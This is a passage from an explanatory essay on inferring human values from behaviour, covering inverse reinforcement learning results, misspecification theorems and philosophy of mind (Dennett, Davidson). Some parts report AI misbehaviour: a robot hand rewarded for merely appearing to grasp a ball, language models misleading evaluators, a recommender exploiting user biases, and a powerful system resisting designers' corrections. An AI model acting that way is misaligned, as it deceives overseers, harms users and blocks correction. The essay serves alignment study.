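The method in the last row predicted behaviour better than the others. On grids with new walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the method that started from perfect planning. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, and it recovered the same 2.6 per cent for every kind of walker. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this.

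Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because a network only approximates planning. When they replaced the network with an almost exact calculation that assumed good planning, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward for the perfect planner, compared with 86.9 per cent for the method with known rewards. For hyperbolic discounters without noise, the calculation recovered 96 to 97 per cent even though it ignored their bias, while learning the bias recovered 91 to 92 per cent. For an otherwise perfect planner with random noise, the calculation recovered only 8.7 per cent.

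The scores are good partly because the test is easy. Shah and colleagues suggest that a method can do well on these grids just by finding the best square, since a planner can then move there and stay. A system that helps a person would have to know much more than what she likes best.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a method that interpreted every action correctly would miss most of what people care about, because the situations that would reveal most of it never arise. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Emmanuel Macron's cousin, who surely does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We know this without having seen the cousin near a scorpion, because we assume the cousin wants to stay healthy. De Font-Reaulx proposes that AI systems should likewise infer values they have not observed from values they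 already know.

The proposal rests on a formula for the value of an outcome o, where r(o) is what the person thinks o is worth for its own sake:

V(o) = r(o) + sum of the impacts of o on other outcomes

The impact of o on another outcome is the expected value of that outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o does not happen. Both expected values depend on what the person believes. Suppose Miriam does not care about vaccines for their own sake, scores having the flu at −100, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 points to her. Conversely, if we see her get the vaccine, we can infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

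An ordinary reward function could record the six points but not the reason for them. A system that had learned only "vaccination is good" would keep booking appointments even if a new strain made the vaccine useless.

The formula separates two reasons Ines might have for valuing the motorway. If she values it only because she thinks it is quicker, its value disappears once she learns the true times. If she likes straight roads for their own sake, that value is in r(o) and remains. But to apply the formula, we must already know what she believes and what she values for its own sake, so the method can only derive further values from ones we already know. It also assumes that people recognise what their own aims require. Somebody who wants healthy teeth but has never connected this with flossing may not value flossing.

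De Font-Reaulx considers a man who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses his beliefs, but not if it uses accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which beliefs an AI system should use when it decides whether to help the man smoke.

### Using people's judgements about mistakes

Armstrong has responded to his own theorem by looking for the missing normative assumptions in human judgement. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) treats such assumptions like labelled examples in machine learning. Somebody has to tell a program which parts of behaviour express values, just as somebody has to tell a program that sorts photographs which ones show cats.

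Some of the labels are so obvious that people rarely state them. For example, a man who goes red in the face and shouts insults at you is probably angry, and this is a bad thing. Others are rules for settling conflicts among a person's values, such as ranking moral convictions above tastes in food. Others describe how people would like to be, such as free of unconscious prejudices, or how their values should extend to situations nobody has faced before.

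For Ines, a useful label might be that a routine people say they have never got round to changing is a habit, not a preference. Her own remarks would then count as evidence. This approach needs enough judgements for a program to learn how people distinguish biases from preferences, but not a complete theory of bias. Any disagreement among those judgements carries over into what the program learns. For example, people who have thought hard about the Allais gambles still disagree about which choices are mistakes.

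Gorman and Armstrong think nobody could write out the full list of assumptions by hand, partly because people are unaware of many they make. A language model trained on human writing might supply many of them at once, as the title of *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* suggests, but it would presumably also supply common misconceptions about what is good for people. Otherwise, Gorman and Armstrong expect designers to try some assumptions, see what the system does and then add more. Until the designers finish, the system is pursuing something other than human values, and if it is already powerful, it may have reason to stop them from adding the rest.

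### Accurate predictions from wrong values

All of these approaches can fail if an assumption is false, even when their predictions are good. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* calls a model *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data, and *misspecified* if no setting does. With enough data, a well-specified model will generally estimate unobservable quantities correctly, but a misspecified model may not, however much data it has.

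Suppose a shop's records show which drinks people bought but not how hot it was. A model of the customers' tastes may attribute the effect of the heat to something else that varies with the weather. Or it may estimate that people care little which drink they get, because their choices seem erratic. In both cases the model can predict purchases well, but the quantity its designer named "utility" may not match anyone's actual tastes.

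In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a student has nine days to write a paper. Writing is tedious, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a perfectly rational student would either write the paper on the first day or never write it. This student waits until the ninth day. After she has relaxed for six days, a noisy-rationality model assigns a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she then writes it, the model can fit the whole sequence only as very erratic behaviour, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

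They also imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if it gets a few details of her plan wrong, its accuracy drops below 99 per cent. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong values.

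One might object that she would work differently if she enjoyed the task, so more detailed predictions would favour the model that describes her motives correctly. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but not reassuring. Linguists expected programs built around grammatical structure to be better at predicting the next word, but simpler programs without it outperformed them.

Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions in many situations, including ones that have not occurred. For example, if somebody cancelled the goal on day 50, a person who enjoyed the work would carry on, while a person who wanted the result would stop. This test would catch many errors but not all of them, because even knowing what a person would do in every situation does not determine their values.

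### How wrong the assumed planner can be

No model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will still identify the best policy if the person takes the best action more often than any other, however she distributes her errors among the rest. This condition is fairly permissive, but Ines does not meet it under the habit account, since she usually takes the worse road.

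If a system needs to rank all policies correctly, for example because the best one is unavailable, the person must follow the exponential formula exactly, and only the amount of noise can be unknown. An algorithm that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error.

In these theorems, an inferred reward function is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how wrong it could be, on a scale from 0 for reward functions that rank all policies the same way to 1 for those that rank them in reverse order. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can produce an inferred reward function almost as far from the true one as possible. This holds under noisy rationality and any other model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

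This can happen when Ines barely cares which road she takes. If β is 1 and the back road is worth 0.01 points more to her than the motorway, she takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings. If it is worth 0.01 points less, she takes it on 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point in counting her trips therefore reverses which road we infer she prefers.

The same paper found that a tiny error about how people discount the future can have a large effect. Suppose an algorithm assumes that Ines gives tomorrow's rewards 98 per cent of the weight of today's. It could infer that she loses 98,000 points today by taking the motorway and gains 100,000 tomorrow. At 98 per cent these amounts cancel, as in reward shaping, so the data can't rule them out. If the true figure is 99 per cent, tomorrow's gain is worth 99,000 points today. The motorway then appears 1,000 points better than it is, enough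 to outweigh any difference in travel time. Psychologists' estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so nobody can expect to get the figure exactly right.

A sensible algorithm would not infer two enormous payments that cancel each other out. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the limits do not exclude the true one. The theorems show what an algorithm cannot guarantee, but not how often an ordinary algorithm would make serious errors.

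### Biases that reveal more than rationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied average results in simulations and found that a bias can help with inferring a person's reward function. They had to simulate people because a real person's reward function can't be observed directly, and any experimenter who tried to measure it would first have to assume something about that person's biases.

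Random errors can reveal how much a person cares about something. Suppose Ines cared only about time and β were 0.25. She would take the back road on 88 per cent of mornings if she lost one point per minute, and on 55 per cent if she lost a tenth of a point per minute. A perfect planner would take it every morning in both cases.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect with systematic errors. They tested eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control, in small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. Seven of the eight, at some strength, let an observer who knew the bias learn more from the biased person than from a rational one.

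They also tried a driving simulator with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function she had. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, and merged if it did not. An observer who knew how far ahead the three-step driver planned gave her true reward function a probability of about 50 per cent, on a logarithmic average. For the seven-step driver, the figure was 25 per cent, no better than guessing among the four.

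Wrongly assuming noisy rationality could give worse results than making no inference at all. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never considers a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality takes this as evidence that the distant reward is not worth much to her. Each time she repeats the walk, the observer becomes more confident in this mistake, and ends up more wrong than if they had kept their initial guess.

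But the observer did not need an exact model. In many cases, observers who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength still did better than those who assumed noisy rationality. This was true even when they confused two forms of short-sightedness, discounting the future steeply and ignoring everything beyond a certain point. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's worst cases, though each simulated person had only one bias, and real people have many.

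### Evaluators who misjudge what an AI did

Companies train language models partly on human comparisons of their outputs, treating each comparison as evidence of what people want. This goes wrong if the evaluator is mistaken about what the AI did. In an early example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it seemed to be holding the ball. The training therefore rewarded the robot for appearing to grasp the ball. Language models have since misled people who had too little time or expertise to check their answers.

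Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes, and crediting the approval to the behaviour that the evaluator thought they saw. They describe behaviour by its *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball:

evaluator's score = sum of (believed strength of each feature × how much the evaluator values it)

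true worth = sum of (actual strength of each feature × how much the evaluator values it)

Suppose an evaluator believes that one clip shows a grasp and a smooth movement, and scores it 10. She believes that a second clip shows a grasp and a jerky movement, and scores it 8. So she values a grasp at 8 and smoothness at 2. If the hand in the first clip never touched the ball, that clip is worth only 2 to her, although she scored it 10.

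The first clip alone would not have been enough, since 10 could be any mixture of the two features. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what she has seen vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

Nobody has a full list of the features that an evaluator thinks in. Lang and Forré show that a different set of features can replace them if a linear formula translates it into the evaluator's own features in a way that is consistent with her beliefs. They suggest, but have not tested, that the internal representations of large AI models could provide such a set.

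Their method still depends on knowing what the evaluator believed. Someone who saw that the hand had missed and enjoys near misses might also have scored the first clip 10. Treating her approval as a mistake is reasonable, but her scores do not show that it was one.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions. Many algorithms assume that people prefer whichever clip earns more reward, but people may prefer the clip that shows better decisions. In the study's driving game, a car loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. A clip in which the car picks up a coin and heads the wrong way can therefore earn more than one in which it drives towards its destination without reaching it. If an algorithm assumes the wrong standard, it will learn the wrong rewards.

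The researchers tried three ways of getting people to use a chosen standard. Showing people the relevant totals brought their answers close to the standard, but this is possible only if the reward function is already known. Training people to apply the standard also worked in the original game, but when they moved to a new task, they stopped conforming to one of the two standards, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question helped in some settings and had no clear effect in others.

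Most comparisons used to train language models concern single answers, where these standards hardly differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more as training covers longer tasks. They also review recent evidence that people's answers depend on the circumstances. People who believe they are training an AI system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have, and people interpret the same instructions about helpfulness and harm differently. Instructing everyone to use one formula would remove some of this variation, but their answers would no longer reflect any concern that the formula leaves out.

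### Why learned biases can be dangerous

A system that knows people's biases can use them to work out what people want, or to take advantage of them. Gorman and Armstrong compared the two kinds of knowledge in a simulation of a video service. Every day, the service picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and its goal is for the user to watch to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user likes, such as genre and story. Five others are tricks, such as cliffhangers. The probability of watching to the end is

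P(watch) = exp(−a − b)

where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's tastes, and b is the squared distance between its tricks and the tricks that work on that user. The user's benefit is 10 − 100a, compared with doing something else, so only the match with her tastes does her any good.

Suppose one video is a mediocre match for her tastes (a = 0.15) but uses exactly the right tricks (b = 0). She finishes it with a probability of 86 per cent and is five points worse off. Another video matches her tastes well (a = 0.02) but uses the wrong tricks (b = 0.5). It would leave her eight points better off, but she finishes it only 59 per cent of the time, so a service that picks the video she is most likely to finish will choose the first.

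Across 150 simulated users, a service that knew both their tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos and left them about 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. A service that chose videos to suit users' tastes got them to finish 46 per cent and left them about three points better off. Two other services aimed to get users to finish videos, but one started out knowing only their tastes and the other only their weaknesses. The first did the least harm initially, because it could only appeal to users' tastes, and did more harm as it learned their weaknesses. The second began by exploiting users' weaknesses and did less harm as it learned their tastes.

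The ranking follows largely from Gorman and Armstrong's modelling assumption that tricks never benefit anyone. Whether knowledge of biases is harmful also depends on a system's goal. A navigation app designed to help Ines, for example, needs to know whether she has a motorway habit. But the simulation does describe a real problem for systems whose goals are not yet right, which include every system still learning human values.

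Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly, instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. This is hard because a system that learns values first cannot get them from behaviour alone. It needs other evidence, such as people's explicit judgements or what goes on inside their heads.

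## Looking inside the person, and whether values are there to be found

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only what a person does, and Ines's driving would look the same under the straight-road account and the habit account. Suppose we could also watch her brain as she drives up to the motorway junction. If her brain compared the two roads every morning and rated the straight one higher, we would favour the straight-road account. If a stored routine took her onto the motorway before any comparison began, we would favour the habit account.

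Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of its policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the mechanism, meaning what each part computes and which parts feed into which. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds correct labels for the parts, such as "beliefs" or "preferences". An engineer inspecting an opaque model knows the mechanism but not the labels. People's knowledge of each other mixes the first and third levels. When we see somebody freeze on a stage, we assume they feel fear, though we know almost nothing about the mechanism.

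Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, since one can always add a calculation whose result goes unused, and the parts of any one mechanism can be labelled in many ways. Simplicity is a good guide to the mechanism, and it is why nobody believes that angels push particles around in exact imitation of general relativity. It is a poor guide to the labels. If two parts of a mechanism both take in observations and send their results to a third part, which picks the action, we can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" on the first two without changing the diagram. We could also call nearly the whole mechanism the "action selector" and let "preferences" be a wire that passes information along. This is the indifferent planner again, and it is simpler than a sensible labelling because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

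Armstrong's remedy is to add requirements for what counts as a preference. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part of Ines's brain that changes with every glance at the traffic probably holds beliefs. Each requirement rules out some labellings, but people have to supply the requirements themselves, because the mechanism contains no definition of "preference". Armstrong hopes that a few requirements will be enough to sort a human brain into recognisable parts. He also describes a pessimistic case, in which beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a long list of requirements would fail.

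### Alice's last hand

*Poker example* describes a case, devised by Xavier O'Rourke, in which behaviour does not reveal the motive. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a hand of poker. Bob has raised the bet, and Alice can call, so that they compare cards, or fold and lose what she has already put in. She has four tens, and only one pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want to win money, or she may want to take Bob home and think that he will be more receptive if he wins.

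Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives her a short program, which starts by computing one number:

P = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₂

The first term, h₁, is the chance that her cards beat a random hand. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs and only one of them wins, so h₁ is about 0.999. The second term, h₂, depends on Bob's manner and falls as he looks more confident. Say that it is now 0.2. The weight a determines how much the cards count compared with Bob's manner. The program then compares P with 0.5:

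| Rule | Weight a | P | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call if P is above 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Call | Expects to win, and wants to |
| Call if P is below 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Call | Expects to lose, and wants to |
| Call if P is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | Fold | Expects to lose, and wants to save money |
| Call if P is below 0.5 | 1 | 0.999 | Fold | Expects to win, and wants Bob to have the pot |

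The first two programs both call, one to win Bob's money and the other to lose money to him. Only the rule and the weight inside each program distinguish them.

Watching Alice for longer might not help. If she mainly wants money, she might still accept Bob as a consolation prize, and if she mainly wants Bob, she might have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her is also unreliable, because people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker and attraction. Armstrong later conceded, in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, that we could usually work out what she wants from how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends or what she does after glimpsing his cards. But this works only because we assume that she is like other people. The theorem still allows an agent that wants Bob and always acts like someone who wants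 money, although we would not recognise it as human.

The table's last column also depends on what h₂ means. If Alice thinks that Bob looks confident when he is bluffing, a low h₂ means that she expects to have the better hand. The third program's code is unchanged and it still folds, but it now folds a hand that it expects to win, so it seems to want to lose.

We can check the label by seeing how h₂ behaves on other occasions. If Bob turns out to have had a strong hand, h₂ may be lower the next time he acts in the same manner, and if he had a weak hand, it may be higher. If h₂ changes in this way, it is plausibly an estimate of Alice's chances. The case is stronger if h₂ also rises when her own cards improve.

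The same kind of check can distinguish a mistake from a wish to fail. In the word game Codenames, a player uses a one-word clue to guess which card a teammate means. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", but Alice picks "New York" because her model of Bob's associations puts the coastal city closest to the clue. Every correction moves her model further from the truth. If we could see only that model, we might conclude that she was trying to lose. But if it is part of a larger model of Bob, which she uses whenever she sees him or thinks about him, we can reasonably say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

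In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a reason why such connections matter. We might call one of a thermostat's states the belief that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Fewer other readings of its states would make sense if it also had an eye that recognised shivering people, and fewer still if it knew enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December and had the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Dennett thinks that for a rich enough system only one reading is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

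Even if the label for h₂ is secure, we can only read "call if P is above 0.5" as a wish to win if we assume that the part that picks the action serves Alice's wishes. Somebody could claim instead that she wants to lose and that this part reliably picks the wrong option, which brings back the reversed twin. Most of us would reject that reading, because part of what we mean by wanting something is that it moves people towards getting it. That assumption is modest and reasonable, but it is not in the source code.

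### Preferences that only onlookers compute

A commenter objected to Armstrong's three levels that they presuppose that preferences are somewhere in the mechanism. Perhaps the mechanism has only parameters a, b, c, d and so on, and

preferences = f(a, b, c, d, …)

where the function f is something that people looking at the mechanism compute, and the mechanism never does. We could then inspect every part and find nothing to label.

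Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought some interpretations might still be more natural than others. Another commenter supported this with an example from hockey. When two teams change ends for the second period, every player's direction of play reverses, but a description based on what each team wants needs only one small change. That makes the description useful for predicting hockey. Armstrong replied that humans have a built-in talent for thinking about minds, which makes it easy for us to separate a person's preferences from everything else about her. The division that best shortens a description of her may be a different one.

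Something can be real without being one of an object's parts. A centre of gravity, for example, is a point we calculate from those parts, and it helps us predict when the object will tip over. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless. If values are a function that onlookers compute, they could be real in the same way as centres of gravity. The difficulty is that the habit account and the straight-road account of Ines are both functions of this kind, and both are useful.

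### Values as states of the brain

The everyday argument for looking inside starts from the premise that either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't. If you do, that is an objective fact about you, so your brain must be in some particular physical state. Someone who knew enough physiology could then discover this belief even if you kept silent or lied. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong version of this view, on which beliefs are formulas in an inner language of thought. The argument seems to work equally well for wants. It also explains how wants can make people act, since a brain state, unlike an onlooker's description, can move an arm.

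Dennett questions that last step. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will come to believe there is a free lunch. Their beliefs predict the size of the crowd much better than the colour of the lettering does. For Dennett, finding a pattern like this is already finding a cause, whether or not each belief is a separate item in the head.

Armstrong has suggested that a brain state expressing a value might be a partial model of a situation, real or imagined, in which some outcomes are marked as better than others. People form such models continually, and he calls a model together with its mark a *proto-preference*, such as "If someone is drowning, I should help them." *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three ways to find out about these models. One is to read them directly from the brain, which could distinguish two people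 who behave identically. Another is to look for regret and surprise, which occur when events differ from a model's predictions. The third is to trust what people say when they have little reason to lie, such as when a relaxed person confides in an impersonal computer.

A critic questioned Armstrong about this proposal. When Ines imagines her sister's commute, her brain contains a model of her sister, including what her sister likes, and a scanner must not record those likes as Ines's own. Another problem is whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they do not, although a person's attitude to her own reflexes does. The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to read such models from a brain within ten years, but still considered this the most promising approach to learning human values. Better scanners would resolve the worry about feasibility, but they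 would not settle which of the likes and reflexes found in Ines's brain count as her own values.

Armstrong writes that human values "don't exist in the world", whereas people's models of each other's values do, and he does not think the brain contains finished values. The critic objected that a person can be wrong about somebody else's values. Armstrong asked what it would mean for that somebody to "actually" have different ones. The critic's best answer was that someone's actual values are what one would conclude they are after a lot more thought and information, which still defines values by a judge's opinion.

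### Values as interpretations

Dennett made this dependence on a judge into a theory. We adopt the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want. For people, these wants start with survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain, procreation and entertainment. We then predict that it will do whatever serves its wants, given its beliefs. We begin by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations where we have to. On Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

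Dennett's first statement of the idea, *Intentional Systems* (1971), said that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it, which seems to make wanting depend on who is looking. Ten years later he discouraged that reading, saying that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. Martians might calculate every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors without thinking of the broker as wanting anything. But they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* says much the same about hunger. An animal seeks food in many ways, and no single chemical explanation covers just those ways.

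One objection is that the theory attributes beliefs and desires too freely. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match, so they gave us no new predictions. The same test excludes the account on which Ines wants to do exactly what she does, but not the habit account or the straight-road account, because each of those gives a short rule that predicts what she will do on mornings we have not seen.

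Dennett thinks that when two good interpretations of a person compete, there may be nothing deeper to show which is right. He starts with a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, except that some of the dots are wrong. A pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of all the dots, so "bars with 25 per cent noise" can describe a real pattern. Similarly, Brown and Jones might each have a compact interpretation of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Each predicts her well and dismisses the failures as noise, but they count different things as failures. In a footnote, Dennett mentions two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and he says that the question of who is right has no answer. The dispute about Ines's motorway is the same, with Ines in place of the machine.

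Another philosopher, Donald Davidson, reached a similar view from the study of language. Suppose a visitor hears a stranger say "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. Whether the stranger holds a sentence true depends on what it means and on what he believes, and the visitor knows neither. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls this the problem of too many unknowns, and it has the same form as the equation p(R) = π. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas) quotes his solution, which was "holding one factor steady while the other is studied". Under his *principle of charity*, the visitor assumes that the stranger reasons consistently and believes what the visitor would believe in his place. Davidson thought interpretation required this assumption, because somebody whose behaviour showed no such consistency would have no thoughts to interpret.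 *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) still defends the claim that the principle is not optional.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, applies the same idea to values. He argues that we can make sense of what other people want only by fitting it, to some extent, to what we ourselves think worth wanting. He denies that this makes our judgments subjective, because we have no other notion of what people's desires are really like. He also argues that we can't attribute goals to a system from its program or physiology alone, without its history of dealing with the world and with others. Armstrong's check on h₂, which looks at what happens after Bob shows his cards, supports this last claim.

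Charity explains why we never seriously consider that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he beat Deep Blue, but it is less reliable for ordinary failings. Davidson leaves room for irrationality. On day 364, Ines may judge that waiting for the $60 is best, all things considered, and take the $50 anyway. Her impulse causes her action without giving her a good reason for it, so she acts wrongly by her own standards. But she makes no such judgement on the way to work, because she has never reconsidered her route. A charitable interpreter looking for a good reason will conclude that she values straight roads, which is a mistake if she takes the route only out of old habit.

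### A question that may have no answer

Christiano, who posed the easy goal inference problem, came to suspect that it has no solution. In a discussion of AI systems that learn values, he called it "probably just ill-posed/incoherent" and advised against any approach that depends on solving it. His evidence was indirect, since he knew of no credible strategy and the insight that would change his mind seemed quite different from anything ordinary AI progress would produce.

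The philosophical literature has better arguments for his suspicion. Dennett compares people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs to a partly melted amplifier, which still has a physical structure but no longer matches any wiring diagram. He thinks there is no fact about exactly what such people believe or want. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the AI pioneer John McCarthy argues that words like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, and that they unfairly lose that meaning if we demand a definition for every possible state of the world. "Wants a short drive" may be a concept of this kind. It explains well why Ines is annoyed in traffic, but it stops being useful when we ask whether she wants a short drive on the mornings when she takes the longer road without thinking.

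Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if several interpretations fit equally well. W. V. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what people mean. Davidson compared the rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones may make different predictions, even about whether Ella will kill herself. The comparison also fails for Ines, because the two accounts of her can agree on every prediction and still lead to opposite advice, while the choice of temperature scale makes no difference to what anyone should do.

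The ill-posedness view is most convincing when limited to cases like Ines's. She does not want to crash, and any interpretation that people would actually use leads to that conclusion. Dennett himself thinks that radically different interpretations of a whole human being are a negligible worry in practice. But good interpretations differ about biases and tastes, and those are the cases in which a designer needs an answer.

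### Testing the positions on a theory of the brain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the brain as having two parts that seem to correspond to a reward function and a planner, which looks promising for anyone searching for values in it. In his account, innate circuits, mostly in the brainstem and hypothalamus, steer the rest of the brain by supplying rewards for things like eating when hungry or impressing one's friends. The rest of the brain learns during life how the world works and what tends to bring those rewards.

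These circuits fit badly as values, even though they are the obvious candidates if values are brain states. Byrnes suspects that one of them detects snakes by the way they slither. Such a circuit would also respond to a film of a snake, but we would hardly say that the person values avoiding films. Learned motives raise a further problem. Byrnes says that social drives and particular circumstances led him to think it good to act with integrity, and that he now feels some pull towards it even when he is sure nobody would find out. The anatomy is the same whether or not we count learned motives as values. If we count only the innate rewards, his integrity is a strategy for winning approval that has outlived its purpose, much like Ines's motorway habit. Counting learned motives as well makes his integrity a value, but it might make her motorway habit one too.

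A rival account holds that human values are mainly concepts learned from language and culture, and that innate rewards give little guidance once a person has food and shelter. Byrnes replies that the wish to impress one's friends is as basic a reward as food and does not go away. The two sides disagree about some facts, such as how strongly innate drives influence well-fed adults. But they agree that innate rewards exist and that culture shapes what people pursue, so part of their dispute is over which of these to call "values".

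Someone who thinks values are interpretations can accept either account, and would use the circuits to check an interpretation. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that an interpretation that has to hold in new situations should match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. The rival account is that the brain stores routines that once worked and keeps running them after the reasons for them have gone. If Ines's trip to work, for instance, runs on such a routine, then when the junction moves, this habit account should predict her behaviour better than the straight-road account does. A list of her past journeys would not contain this evidence. Even with it, we would not know whether she has come to like the routine.

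Ordinary mixed motives are the best support for the ill-posedness view. Byrnes endorses the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of why people plan to study Swahili and never do: thinking about studying it is rewarding, and studying it is not. Both facts are about the same person, and no circuit in her brain marks either one as her real preference. Byrnes thinks that desires about which desires to have, such as the common wish to follow one's plans more, come disproportionately from the drive for status, and are simpler and more consistent for that reason. If he is right, that wish is a weaker reason to side with the plan, and asking people to reflect on their values will partly reveal what they think would impress others.

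### What a designer can do

If values were brain states with clear boundaries, a designer would need to measure them, and people's opinions would matter only as evidence. The system would still have to translate what a person wants into its own, more accurate picture of the world. Her proto-preferences use her own concepts, so if she misunderstands engineering, a system that relied on her models would be limited by that misunderstanding.

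If values are interpretations, somebody may choose where to draw the line between value and mistake, within the limits set by behaviour and mechanism. Dennett leaves this choice to the observer, who can make it on any practical grounds. That is harmless when the observer only wants to predict what the person will do, but dangerous when the observer acts on the person's behalf and also has interests of its own. For example, a company that earns money from motorway tolls would have a financial reason to favour the straight-road account.

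Armstrong would separate values from irrationality using the assumptions that people already share about one another, such as that being drunk makes a person less rational. He argues that a system that learned these assumptions could apply them to anyone, whereas a system that learned one person's values would know little about the next person's. His critic replied that extracting the assumptions from people is no easier than extracting the values, and Armstrong accepted this. The approach also fails where people disagree, and strangers have no settled opinion about Ines's route.

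Ines could draw the line herself, and she seems the right person to do it, since the question concerns only her mornings. Her answer may then be a decision rather than a report. Dennett illustrates this with a customer who asks for some baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" The customer had no number in mind, but after naming one he has an interest in getting exactly that many. If Ines tells her navigation app to treat the motorway as a habit, the app can follow the instruction even if there was no fact about whether it was a habit before she spoke.

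A designer who thinks the question has no answer can try to build a system that doesn't need to separate values from irrationality. Christiano noted that the ways he knew of avoiding goal inference all rely on human behaviour alone. One is to imitate the user, and another is to take whichever action the user would approve of most highly. For example, the app can show Ines both travel times and ask whether she would like the back road this morning. If she says yes, she saves eight minutes, and if she says no, she stays on the motorway. The app can do this without a model of why she used to take the motorway.

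A system that searches for plans its user would approve of can do better than one that copies her, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have found. For example, finding a solution to a puzzle with thousands of yes-or-no choices could take a lifetime, but checking one takes minutes. The system can give her the solution without any theory of her mistakes.

But approval is behaviour too, and biases affect it. Ines will approve of taking the $50 if asked on day 364, but not if asked a year earlier, so a designer who decides when to ask her makes a normative assumption, though a milder one than a complete theory of her errors. The method also requires her to foresee what a plan will do. She can judge two roads from their travel times. But when only the system can predict a plan's effects, her approval reflects what she thinks will happen, and the system may have information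 showing that she is wrong.

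## Whether a good predictor of people must contain their values

A system that can predict which plans Ines would approve of must have learned a great deal about her. A designer might hope that it has learned what she wants, and that somebody could open it up and read the answer. This hope combines three claims:

- *Presence*: the information about her values is somewhere in the model.
- *Simplicity*: a small part of the model, or a short formula applied to its internal numbers, gives that information, so somebody could find it.
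- *Recognisability*: whoever found it could tell that it represents her values and not her biases.

Accurate prediction is good evidence of presence. It is weaker evidence of simplicity, and it hardly bears on recognisability at all.

### Simulated molecules and trees

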